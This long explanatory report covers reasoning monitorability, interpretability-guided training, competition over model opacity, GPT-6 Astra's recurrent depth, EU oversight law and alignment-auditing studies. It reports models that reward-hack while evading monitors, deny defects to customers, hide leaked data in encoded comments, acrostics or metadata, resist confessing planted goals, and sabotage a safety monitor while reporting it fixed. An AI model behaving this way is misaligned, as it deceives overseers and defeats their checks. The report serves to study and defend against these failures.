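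Grading only a model's answers still puts some pressure on its reasoning, because the same parameters produce both. The research note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* tests this by penalising a model for using the word "detector" in its output, then checking whether the word also becomes rarer in its reasoning. Redwood Research's reviewer notes that researchers have observed such spillover and that it may matter more than the small amount of accidental grading. A ban on grading chains of thought is therefore sensible but may not be enough to keep them informative.

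### Training on the signal an auditor uses

A developer can also reward a model directly for satisfying the auditor's tool. Anwar and colleagues did this with a 7-billion-parameter model, rewarding it for writing programs that passed a set of visible tests and for not being flagged by a monitor. They trained three versions and chose the one that cheated most. Of that version's programs, 86% passed the visible tests but failed the full set, and the monitor flagged only 1.4% of these. An auditor relying on the monitor would have concluded that the model almost never cheated.

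The same concern applies to tools that read a model's internals. Goodfire, the startup that published Cammarata's essay, has defended using interpretability to steer training. Critics call this "the most forbidden technique". They argue that if a developer penalises whatever a detector finds, the model can learn to produce the same bad behaviour from activations the detector does not recognise. The developer would then have neither a working detector nor the chance to correct the fault.

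Goodfire says it is aware of the risk and is managing it. It proposes splitting each training step's change to the parameters into components with recognisable meanings and applying only the ones it wants. For example, the developer might keep the part that makes a model more accurate and discard the part that makes it flatter the user. Unlike a simple penalty, this method doesn't reward the model for a low detector reading.

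This makes the crudest form of evasion less likely, but it does not fully answer the critics. If the tool mislabels part of an update, that part gets through, and the model could accumulate those mislabeled changes over many thousands of steps. So far, the evidence on whether this happens in practice comes from small models.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) offers some support for Goodfire's side. A probe is a small classifier that reads activations. The researchers trained two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, against probes for harmfulness, then fitted new probes from scratch. The new probes separated harmful from harmless cases about as well as before, with an AUC of 0.87 to 0.88 for one model (0.88 originally) and 0.90 for the other (0.89 originally). But some later layers became harder to read when the researchers kept retraining the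 probe during training.

The new probes needed fresh labelled examples, which an auditor may not have for a fault nobody has thought of. A developer who trains on one interpretability signal should at least keep another for auditing only. This protection weakens if the developer keeps retraining until the reserved signal looks good.

### Training reasoning to be more informative

Anwar and colleagues propose rewarding informative reasoning without consulting any monitor. For each prompt *x*, the model produces *n* chains of thought *z*, each followed by an output *o*. The reward for the *i*th pair is

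*r*ᵢ = (1/|*o*ᵢ|) × [ log *p*(*o*ᵢ | *x*, *z*ᵢ) − log( (1/*n*) Σₖ *p*(*o*ᵢ | *x*, *z*ₖ) ) ]

where |*o*ᵢ| is the output's length in tokens and *p* is the probability that the model assigns to the output. The reward measures how much more likely an output is after its own reasoning than after the average reasoning for the same prompt. Suppose a one-token answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain of thought and 0.1 after each of three others. The average is 0.275, so the reward is log(0.8/0.275), or about 1.07. If the answer were equally likely after all four, its reasoning would tell an observer nothing about it and the reward would be zero.

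As a safeguard, the method caps the reward for the most informative quarter of the chains, so that training focuses on the rest. A second safeguard penalises the model for changing which outputs follow a given chain of thought, because the model could otherwise raise its reward by giving ordinary words private meanings.

The researchers first applied the method to the model they had trained to be brief. On science questions similar to its training data, the method recovered 56% of the lost monitorability and kept 80% of the token savings. It recovered 42% on a broad knowledge test and 24% on competition mathematics. The abstract's claim that the method recovers "most or all" of the loss is too strong for these results. The raw scores in the appendix are also inconsistent with the percentages. The retrained model's score on the science questions is 3.465 in the appendix, slightly below the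 3.480 reported in the main text for the same model before retraining.

The gains were clearer in the model that cheated at programming and in a version of GPT-OSS-120B that had learned from invented documents to deny product defects to customers and to reason less openly about it. The last row of the table shows the rate of misbehaviour multiplied by the share that the monitor missed.

| | Cheating programmer, before | After | Customer support, before | After |
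|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour | 86% | 27% | 56% | 25% |
| Share of misbehaviour the monitor caught | 1.4% | 37% | 40% | 93% |
| Misbehaviour the monitor missed, as a share of runs | about 85% | about 17% | about 34% | about 2% |

The monitor's false alarms about the programmer rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Much of the improvement came from a change in behaviour, as the programmer wrote correct code in 49% of cases instead of 11%. That change is welcome, but it means the method alters what a model does as well as exposing it, so an auditor who wants to study the original fault may find much of it gone.

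Anwar and colleagues had deliberately degraded the models in all three recovery experiments. They also tried the method on ordinary open models, where the gains were smaller. Monitors predicting whether a 7-billion-parameter model would give an unsafe answer became 3 to 11 percentage points more accurate across three safety tests. The researchers have not yet shown whether the method works on failures that arise naturally in stronger systems, or whether its benefits survive further training.

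## How competition between developers affects what can be inspected

Keeping a model's reasoning readable has drawbacks, such as the extra computation needed to run a smaller model for longer. A developer that accepts these drawbacks can lose customers to one that does not. Competition could therefore make models more opaque even if every developer would prefer to keep them readable.

Competition gives developers a reason to keep details of their models secret. It can also push them towards designs that are cheaper or more capable but leave less for anyone, including their own engineers, to inspect.

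### Why both developers choose opacity

Suppose developers A and B each choose between a readable design and an opaque one that is cheaper to run. The table gives their profits in invented units, with A's profit first.

| | B readable | B opaque |
|---|---|---|
| **A readable** | 5, 5 | 2, 7 |
| **A opaque** | 7, 2 | 4, 4 |

If B keeps its model readable, A earns 5 with a readable model and 7 with an opaque one, because the opaque model is cheaper and takes some of B's customers. If B's model is opaque, A earns 2 with a readable model and 4 with an opaque one. A gains 2 from opacity whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both choose opaque models and earn 4 each, although each would have earned 5 if both had stayed readable. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The table leaves out the public, which bears some of the harm from faults that nobody could find.

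A promise to stay readable doesn't help by itself, since each developer still gains 2 by breaking it. Buyers could change the result by paying a premium for models they can inspect. If the premium were worth 3 to a developer, a readable model would earn 8 against a readable rival and 5 against an opaque one, while an opaque model would still earn 7 and 4. Both developers would then choose readability. If the premium were worth only 1, both would still choose opacity.

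Liability can have the same effect. Suppose an opaque model has an extra 5% chance of causing an accident that costs its developer 60. The expected cost is 3, enough to make opacity unprofitable. But victims have to show that the model caused the harm, and an opaque model leaves them less evidence. If they could prove only half of such cases, the expected cost would fall to 1.5 and opacity would be profitable again.

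A common standard works if breaking it costs more than 2, through fines or lost contracts. It might even work without a penalty, because developers release new models again and again. Each could stay readable for as long as the other does and go opaque permanently after a breach. A developer that breaks the agreement then earns 7 once and 4 in every later round, instead of 5 each time. If it values profit one round later at a fraction δ of profit now, keeping the agreement pays when

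5/(1 − δ) ≥ 7 + 4δ/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to δ ≥ 2/3. This assumes that each developer immediately sees what the other has built. If a breach stays hidden for two rounds, the threshold rises to about 0.82. Secrecy about designs therefore makes it harder to agree on keeping models readable.

This dilemma depends on opacity being profitable. Opacity also makes it harder for a developer to find its own model's faults, and the dilemma disappears if that costs the developer more than 2.

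### Recurrent depth in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Two days earlier, the technology publication The Information had reported that part of the model used a technique called recurrent depth.

An ordinary transformer has to write down an intermediate result when a problem needs more steps than it has layers. A model with recurrent depth feeds the output of a later layer back into an earlier one, so it uses some layers several times before it writes anything. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* gives the example of a four-layer model that runs its layers in the order 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4, which makes eight steps with the parameters of four layers. The intermediate results between passes are lists of numbers that nobody can read as text.

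The reported motive is efficiency. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future*, cites studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. He adds that hiding part of the reasoning makes it harder to distil a model, that is, to train a smaller one on its outputs. This might appeal to a developer worried about copying.

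The Decoder's *Math needs thinking time, everyday knowledge needs memory* describes a small experiment with looping. German researchers built a 12-layer model with about 200 million parameters that could repeat each layer up to three times. It scored 6.4% higher on mathematics than an ordinary 36-layer model that used the same amount of computation. Looping barely helped with everyday knowledge, which a model must store in its parameters. Leading models are thousands of times larger, so the saving in Astra could be quite different.

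OpenAI has confirmed only part of this account. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, called the reporting "confused" but did not deny that Astra uses recurrent depth, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI ‘Thinks.’* Kahn reports that Pachocki and several colleagues said they had limited their use of recurrent depth to keep the model's reasoning legible. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* quotes Pachocki as saying that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current leading models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He promised more details of the architecture later.

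If GPT-4 had 120 layers, which is a guess, Pachocki's statement would allow Astra up to 240 steps between written tokens. Astral Codex Ten points out that a developer could reach the same depth by adding ordinary layers, and nobody protested when earlier models did. How much the model can compute before it has to write something down matters to an auditor, whether the model loops or has more layers. This fits OpenAI's earlier finding that a larger model reasoning briefly is harder to monitor than a smaller one reasoning at length. Looping does, however, add depth without requiring memory for more parameters.

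### Less misbehaviour and less visible reasoning

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, meaning how well an observer can predict a model's behaviour from its written reasoning. OpenAI compared Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in ordinary conditions, without encouraging either to evade monitoring. It used the tests from "Monitoring Monitorability" and a few newer ones, and varied what the monitor could see.

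| What the monitor saw | Astra's score compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | Lower at most lengths of reasoning, with a smaller gap for long reasoning |
| Actions and outputs only | Higher |
| Reasoning, actions and outputs | Lower at most output lengths |

Astra's reasoning was shorter and more often empty or nearly so, which explains most of the gap. When OpenAI compared long reasoning of equal length, the gap largely closed in three types of task. It remained in two others because information OpenAI had added to the task shifted Astra's answers, while the written reasoning made them look independently justified. That would worry a bank more than short reasoning would, because a loan officer can see that an explanation is missing but may not notice that it is wrong.

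The better score for actions is only partly reassuring. In some tests, Astra more often disclosed in its final answers what had influenced them. In another, both models leaked confidential figures, and Astra was easier to catch because it was worse at hiding them. It put the figures in conspicuous encoded comments, while GPT-5.6 Sol hid them in acrostics and image metadata.

OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, attributes its finding of lower monitorability to tests that explicitly asked the model to evade monitoring. This understates the problem, since the decline also appeared without such instructions. When asked to evade monitors, Astra did so more successfully than its predecessor, though it apparently could not hide the reasoning that complex tasks require.

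Astra also misbehaved less. In the launch post, the rate of unwanted behaviour, such as unauthorised purchases or leaks of private data, fell from 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 2.4% for Astra on computer tasks chosen to provoke it. The system card gives 18.8% and 3.4% for a similar comparison. For the launch post, OpenAI ran the models through generic software so that it could also test competitors' models, which may explain the difference. The system card also reports rates of 8.0% and 3.0% for the default user setup, which includes instructions on when the model should ask permission, so users get a smaller improvement than the headline figures suggest.

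These tests measure what the models did, so Astra could not improve its score by writing less. OpenAI also emphasises that flags for serious misbehaviour fell from 73 to 34 in a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks. But it identified misbehaviour in this simulation by judging the chain of thought, so part of the fall could reflect reasoning that reveals less.

Whether more misbehaviour now goes unnoticed depends on both how often the models misbehave and how much of that misbehaviour monitors miss. If a monitor missed 10% of GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour, which occurred in 18.8% of tasks, about 1.9% of tasks would contain unnoticed misbehaviour. Astra misbehaved in 3.4% of tasks, so the monitor would have to miss about 55% of its misbehaviour to reach the same figure. The monitorability tests used different tasks, so the published results don't show how close the miss rate for Astra is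 to 55%.

OpenAI says in the system card that it is confident architectural changes did not cause Astra's greater control over what it writes in its reasoning. That claim does not directly address why the reasoning became shorter and emptier in ordinary use. Gizmodo reports that Tomek Korbak, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, made the broader claim that monitorability fell because the models had become more intelligent. Understanding AI considers both architecture and greater intelligence plausible explanations. It cites an independent test in which models did reasoning tasks without writing out any reasoning, and Astra's odds of success were 8.6 times those of the next best model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1.

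Either more computation per token or better training would produce such a result. To tell which was responsible, OpenAI would have to train a version of Astra without loops on the same data and compare the two models, which would be very expensive. Outside auditors cannot run this experiment, and they may not even see the reasoning that the model writes out. The UK's AI Security Institute found that up to 80% of reasoning summaries were missing from long simulated cyberattacks run through the ordinary customer interface, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

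### Fear of imitation and calls for a standard

The news about Astra came out just after written reasoning had proved valuable in investigating a security breach. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the software company Hugging Face, and outside investigators relied on the agents' chains of thought to work out what had happened. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, who led one of the investigations, said the lack of such records "would have greatly undermined" it. He also said the use of recurrent depth might be the worst development for AI safety so far.

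Several experts who spoke to Kahn were less worried about Astra than about other companies, which they expected to copy the technique and take it further, until models reasoned without any readable text. In the game, too, one developer's gain from opacity gives its rival a reason to follow. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, replied to Pachocki that "even if OpenAI doesn't go further, others might". He urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard with detailed technical specifications.

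Micah Carroll, who leads OpenAI's preparations for AI systems that improve themselves, also said that it was in everyone's interest to agree on shared bounds for monitorability, The Stack reports. A 2025 paper by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues had already asked developers to consider how their decisions affect monitorability. Crouse (2025), in *Monitor AI’s Decision-Making Black Box*, notes that the paper had co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. However, asking developers to consider these effects doesn't stop them from choosing a more profitable design that is harder to monitor.

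OpenAI dismissed that paper's lead authors, Korbak and Balesni, and their colleague Jasmine Wang around the start of October. Understanding AI reports that Korbak and Balesni linked the dismissals to their internal campaign to preserve monitorability, which OpenAI denies. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company said the three had violated policies on handling sensitive information, which they dispute. In an open letter, the three wrote that companies relying on monitorability for safety should not proceed with developments that reduce it further.

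The public evidence does not establish why OpenAI dismissed the three safety researchers. The two sides are closer on policy than the dispute suggests. OpenAI agreed that preserving monitorability requires an industry-wide commitment, including from OpenAI, in a 9 October statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It had already promised in the system card not to accept further decline in monitorability "beyond a limit", but Gizmodo notes that OpenAI did not explain how it would define that limit.

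A useful standard would need a numerical limit. A ban on loops would miss models that gain the same depth from ordinary layers. A cap on the number of layer steps between written tokens would cover both, and Pachocki's comparison with GPT-4 already uses this measure. But a model could stay under the cap and still write uninformative text. A minimum monitorability score would address that, although developers could train their models to do well on the particular tests. A standard that combined the cap with a minimum score and let outsiders check both would be harder to evade, and would let developers see whether their competitors were complying.

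### What developers disclose

Competition reduced disclosure before it affected how models reason. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it cited the competitive landscape and safety as its reasons for not publishing the model's size, architecture, hardware or training data. A developer that publishes such details helps its rivals and gets nothing in return unless they do the same, so each developer has an incentive to keep them secret.

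The Foundation Model Transparency Index, started by researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose about matters such as training data, risk measures and economic impact. The first ten companies averaged 37 in October 2023, according to Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average rose to 58 in 2024 and then fell to 40. The topics companies disclosed least about included their training data and the computation used in training.

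The fall from 58 to 40 overstates the decline, because the 2025 edition introduced new criteria and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* also reports that Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31. The new entrants cannot explain Meta's drop, though the new criteria may explain part of it.

The differences between companies are more informative than the average. Stanford University (2025) describes three groups among the 13 companies, with scores of around 75, 35 and 15, and IBM scored highest. If all developers faced the incentives in the table, they should all have scored near the bottom. Stanford HAI concludes that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, and less on industry-wide incentives.

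A company's incentives may also depend on who its customers are. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* shows that the four companies selling mainly to other businesses were considerably more open than the nine that sell to consumers or to both. The gap was widest for the resources used to build a model, such as data and computing power, where the four scored about five times as many points on average. The game predicts this result if business customers pay for openness. But four companies are a small sample, and a company may publish more because it has fewer secrets that rivals want. The index also measures disclosure, so a high score doesn't mean that anyone can understand the model's computation.

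### Whether understanding can keep pace

In his 2025 essay, Amodei described a race between interpretability and the growing intelligence of models. Competition favors intelligence because a more capable model earns money as soon as it is on sale, while knowledge of how it works may take years to pay off. Researchers also can't study a model until it exists, and a successor may replace it before they finish. Pachocki reached a similar conclusion in an essay a few days after Astra's release. According to The Stack, he wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Pachocki helps run one of the leading labs, so this admission goes against its commercial interest.

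The argument is strongest for the newest models. Researchers can quickly improve their understanding of older ones, as Cammarata's recheck of GPT-2 XL suggests, and tools developed on one model often work on the next. Whether this progress is fast enough depends on how much new models differ from old ones. A switch to reasoning in loops would make even a good tool for reading text less useful.

More efficient models are not always harder to inspect. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models share some attention parameters to save memory, and their circuits depended on fewer heads than Pythia's, although the models also differed in other ways. Looping has limits too. Astral Codex Ten explains that each extra pass uses computation, so with a fixed amount of computation, a model that loops more can write fewer tokens. At some point, another written step improves the answer more than another pass does. Models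 also learn to reason in words from human text, and developers don't yet know how to train them to loop until they have solved a whole problem. These limits keep models reasoning in writing for now, but a better training method could remove the training limit.

Some customers also pay for models they can inspect. Amodei said interpretability could be a commercial advantage in industries that need explanations for decisions. Investors valued Goodfire at $1.25 billion, which shows that they expect demand for tools that find faults inside models. Developers need such tools themselves. OpenAI now monitors Astra's reasoning and actions whenever customers let the model use tools, which it says has a "significant compute cost". OpenAI gets less from that spending if the reasoning becomes less informative.

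Developers can copy a rival's openness as well as its opacity. In September 2026, OpenAI followed Anthropic in promising outside evaluators more access, and Financial Express reports that OpenAI was finalising contracts with them in October. Competitors can easily see and match a public promise, but they may not learn of a change in architecture until someone leaks it.

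## How well people audit AI systems with explanations and internal access

Developers have promised outside evaluators wider access, which will help only if the evaluators can use it to find faults. Lawmakers similarly assume that the staff who supervise AI systems in banks and hospitals can find faults. The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight one of its main safeguards for high-risk uses of AI.

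In experiments, people who could see how a model worked were not always better at catching its mistakes, and many accepted a wrong answer when an AI system suggested it. Auditors who searched a whole model for a planted fault had mixed success, depending on how the developer had trained the model and which tools the auditors had.

### What the AI Act requires of overseers

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, examined the text of the Act that the European Parliament approved in March 2024. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Suppose these rules cover the bank's mortgage model. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the loan officer who oversees it must then be able to:

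- understand what the model can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking it
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely, for instance with a stop button.

Article 26 adds that overseers need competence, training, authority and support.

Some of these demands are concrete, like the stop button, while others are vague, like understanding the model's limits. None sets a minimum for how many errors the officer must catch, so the bank could meet them all and still miss most of the model's mistakes. Sterz and colleagues expect courts will have to work out what "effective" means.

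They suggest that an overseer has to meet four conditions. The officer needs the power to change the outcome, which she lacks if the bank ignores her overrides. She needs to know enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose an action that reduces it. She needs enough self-control to stay attentive and follow through, which is hard in a dull job. And she has to want to reduce the risk, which she may not if her bonus depends on how many loans she processes.

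Opacity mainly affects the second condition, knowledge. Making the model fully readable would not help an officer who has 30 seconds per case or no authority to overrule the model. Sterz and colleagues also use their conditions to find gaps in Article 14. The article barely addresses the overseer's intentions, and it covers the system's output but not its input, even though an officer who reads a score correctly can still miss that a clerk typed in the wrong salary.

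Sterz and colleagues summarise a more basic objection from Green, who reviewed 41 policy documents. Green argues that there is little evidence people can do the supervision these policies rely on, so requiring it may mostly legitimise flawed systems. Green wants that evidence before the law relies on human oversight. It is also a little ironic that organisations often adopt AI because they expect it to outperform their staff, then ask the same staff to catch its errors.

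In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn of an illusion of control, in which overseers are responsible for harm they lack the means to prevent. They still think oversight can work if organisations divide it up. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct individual AI reports as they come in, a developer might track the system's errors over several weeks, and a compliance officer might order retraining. This division makes sense because someone who reviews one case at a time cannot see that a model fails one group of patients more often than another.

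### Explanations and the model's mistakes

A good explanation should help people follow a model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, 2018) reports a series of randomised experiments on this with 3,800 participants. Participants saw functionally identical models that varied in the number of input features and in whether their workings were visible.

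People who saw the workings of a model with few features were better at predicting its output, but no better at following the model when that would have helped them. Seeing the workings also made people worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

One possible reason is that a person can know how a model reaches its output without knowing whether the output is right. Suppose a loan officer can see that a model adds points for income and subtracts points for debts. If a clerk has added an extra zero to the applicant's income, the officer can follow the calculation and find nothing wrong with it, even though the score is too high.

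Caruana and colleagues' readable pneumonia model helped them find a dangerous error, but they were studying the model's rules and had no patient waiting for a decision. A readable model may therefore be more useful for auditing the rules than for checking individual decisions.

In a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's advice, whether the advice was right or wrong.

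In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested assistance from a language model. About 420 people and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered questions that involved reading long texts, looking up facts, solving science problems and spotting deceptive behaviour by AI systems. On the main test set, the model was right 68.9% of the time, while the majority answer of the people who saw each question was right 49.9% of the time.

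The researchers then tried two kinds of assistance on the questions where the model's confidence was lowest. In one, participants saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation. In the other, the model split the question into smaller ones, and participants were asked to answer those where its confidence was low. The table shows how often individual participants were right on the 122 test questions.

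| | Questions the model got right (46) | Questions the model got wrong (76) |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| Model's two best answers | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Question split into parts | 35.8% | 20.5% |

Seeing the two answers raised accuracy by 17.4 points when the model was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that people rely too much on the model. However, the two gains differ by about 12 points, and the published intervals imply a margin of error of about 14 points on that difference, so it could also be due to chance.

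How often people adopted the model's suggestions is more direct evidence. They did so 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong, so they could tell good advice from bad to some extent but still accepted most of the bad advice.

When people saw the two answers, they were right on 38.3% of these questions, slightly more often than the model, at 37.7%. But about two-thirds of their improvement came from questions the model had already answered correctly, which an organisation would have got right by using the model's answers alone.

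The participants were members of the public, and experts might have done better, especially on the science questions. The study also used only one model and one way of presenting its answers.

The questions about deception most closely resemble an auditor's work. In one set, participants read records of an AI agent doing an ordinary office task and judged whether its behaviour was suspicious. In about two-thirds of the records, the agent had also completed a harmful task, such as leaking sensitive information. People were right in 42% of cases and the model in 58%. Someone who called every record suspicious would have been right about 67% of the time.

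Xu and colleagues removed the agents' written reasoning from these records because it would have made the task too easy for both people and AI. That supports keeping reasoning readable.

People did better on a set of conversations in which a chatbot posing as a tutor tried to manipulate its user. They were right 83% of the time, about as often as the model, but they made different mistakes. People noticed when the chatbot was steering a user towards revealing an email address, while the model detected suspicious links. A team of both could catch both problems, but only if its members knew which to trust in each case.

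### Searching a whole model for a planted fault

An auditor who examines a whole model does not know in advance which fault to look for, or whether there is one. To measure how often auditors succeed, researchers train a fault into a model and ask people who don't know what it is to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found the hidden objective in a 2025 test by Anthropic. Human auditors did much worse in an exercise at the UK's AI Security Institute. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports that they correctly classified only one of five models, and two of five once they could also train the models.

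Such tests are hard to repeat because a person who has learned the answer cannot take the same test again. AuditBench therefore uses an AI agent as the auditor. Sheshadri and colleagues gave each version of Llama 3.3 70B, an open Meta model, one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations. They taught each behaviour through either example conversations or invented documents describing it.

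They also trained the models not to confess. A weaker method showed the models example answers that did not reveal their behaviours, and a stronger one also showed them confessions marked as bad examples. Training a model for each of the 14 behaviours with each of four combinations of methods produced 56 models.

The auditing agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the model under audit, and the researchers usually gave it one additional tool. It then made ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right. Three of the tools change how the audited model produces text:

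- With prefilling, the agent writes the first few words of the model's reply and the model has to continue from there.
- With user sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own.
- With text completion, the model continues a piece of plain text outside any conversation.

Each of these tools had a basic version and an assisted version, in which a helper model wrote many varied inputs and returned all the results.

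| Tool, in addition to ordinary chat | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Basic prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5–35.0% |
| Assisted prefilling | 51.6% |
| Assisted user sampling | 53.2% |
| Assisted text completion | 58.0% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The basic versions did not help, partly because the agent used them badly. In two-thirds of the audits that offered text completion, the agent never tried it. The assisted versions worked much better because they did not depend on the agent to think of varied inputs.

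The summaries of test conversations helped the agent find some faults but made it more likely to miss others. With the summaries, it found a tendency to agree with mistaken users in 41 of 64 audits, compared with 17 using chat alone. But it found a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64, compared with 60 without them. The summaries mostly covered other kinds of misbehaviour, and agents that read them explored less on their own.

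Steering requires access to the model's internals because it changes the activations while the model is producing an answer, in this case to make the answer more honest. The steered models often produced false confessions of faults, and the agent wasted effort investigating them.

Other tools that use the model's internals sometimes helped. The agent detected one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 audits using chat alone, 8 of 16 with sparse autoencoders, and 15 of 16 with assisted prefilling. Another model had learned to cheat on programming tests by writing the expected results into its code. The autoencoder gave a good clue by pointing to the tests' input and output formats, but the agent did not recognize the cheating from it and kept asking general questions about puzzles and programming.

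The auditor in these results was a small model. Sheshadri and colleagues think more capable agents may make better use of the same tools. An expert might also have recognised what the programming clue meant.

Training strongly affected how hard the models were to audit. Averaged across the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits of models that had learned their behaviour from documents and received the weaker training against confession. It succeeded in 22.2% of audits of models that had learned from conversations and received the stronger training, and no tool beat ordinary chat there by more than 2.1 percentage points. All 56 models had 70 billion parameters, so size cannot explain the gap.

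Several features of the benchmark probably make the audits look more successful than real ones would be. The agent had ten guesses. The researchers had also trained each fault in deliberately, which may leave clearer traces than a fault that emerges gradually. Every model had a planted fault, so the benchmark cannot show how often the agent would report a fault in a harmless model.

Internal access appeared more useful in an earlier experiment. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that took the test previously given to the four human teams. It found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts and often failed because it stuck to an early idea. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search of the model's training data were key to success.

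AuditBench's agents could not search training data, which may explain part of the difference. The target models also differed, and AuditBench shows how much the choice of target affects results. Anthropic developed and evaluated its agent on the same test, so 42% may overstate how well it would do on a new model.

Together, the two experiments support giving auditors a variety of tools. Software that tries many different prompts looks valuable, as does access to training data. Access to a model's internals helps in some audits, but it can do more harm than good when the auditor cannot interpret the results.

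### What a human reader adds to an automated audit

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a person working with an automated agent. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two versions without this training. The agent tested the models in about 2,100 conversations, scored the results and wrote reports. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

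He classified all five correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for the other two. The agent's reports and average scores had exposed only one saboteur. He found the other two saboteurs by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores.

The agent had usually flagged these conversations correctly but lost the evidence when it combined the results. Suppose 20 conversations out of 2,000 contain blatant sabotage and score 10, while the rest score 3. The average rises only from 3 to 3.07, which nobody would notice, but an auditor who reads the 20 highest-scoring conversations sees only sabotage.

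The two harmless models also misbehaved more than the models Anthropic sells, which made the saboteurs harder to identify. The scores alone would have distinguished all three saboteurs from an ordinary commercial model.

The test was also easy in other ways, because the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide and their actions were sometimes obvious. One saboteur, asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, emptied the monitor's lists of warning signs and reported the problem as fixed. Another wrote in its reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic.

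The study also involved only one auditor and five models. Someone tossing a coin for each model would get all five right about once in 32 attempts. The auditor was doing much more than guessing, because he could point to specific acts of sabotage, but five models are too few to estimate how often such audits would succeed.

### When the auditor cannot do the task alone

The auditor in that experiment could recognise sabotage when he saw it. In many jobs, overseers are less accurate than the system they check, and it is not obvious what they should do when they disagree with it.

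Suppose that in 90% of cases the bank's model correctly predicts whether an applicant will repay, while a loan officer working alone is right in 70%. If their mistakes are independent, only the model is right in 0.9 × 0.3 = 27% of cases, and only the officer is right in 0.7 × 0.1 = 7%. They therefore disagree in 34% of cases, and the model is right in about four-fifths of those.

An officer who overrides the model whenever she disagrees with it would lower the bank's accuracy from 90% to 70%. If she never overrides it, accuracy stays at 90%. To raise it, she has to override the model in enough of the 7% of cases where only she is right, without also overriding it in many of the 27% where only the model is right.

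An officer with 95% accuracy would be right when the model was wrong in 9.5% of all cases, and wrong when it was right in 4.5%, so overriding the model at every disagreement would improve accuracy. If their mistakes are independent, this policy helps only when the overseer is more accurate than the model. In that case the bank uses the model to save time or money, since its officer already makes better decisions.

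Xu and colleagues' results fit this pattern. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions. Judging by the overall accuracy figures, the model was right and people wrong roughly three times as often. Someone who always knew which to trust could have raised accuracy only from the model's 68.9% to about 78%.

The researchers tried using the human answer when the model seemed unsure and the model's answer otherwise. This raised accuracy to 69.3%, but the gain was not statistically significant. On the deception questions, the model was as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence could not be used to decide when a person should step in.

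Overseers can still help with tasks they could not do alone if checking an answer is easier than finding it. In Xu and colleagues' study, suggested answers were most useful for long texts, because readers then knew which passage to look for. A suggestion was more dangerous when checking it took as much work as solving the problem. On tedious logic puzzles, for example, some people seem to have accepted a wrong answer to save effort.

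Splitting a question into parts can also make checking easier. It raised accuracy by 25 points on reading questions and by 10 on factual ones, but reduced it by 41.7 points on graduate-level science questions. Each result comes from 30 questions or fewer, so the exact sizes are unreliable. The method made no difference on the deception questions because GPT-5-mini split up the subject of the conversation and left out whether the AI was behaving suspiciously, so people reading a conversation about gardening were checking the gardening advice.

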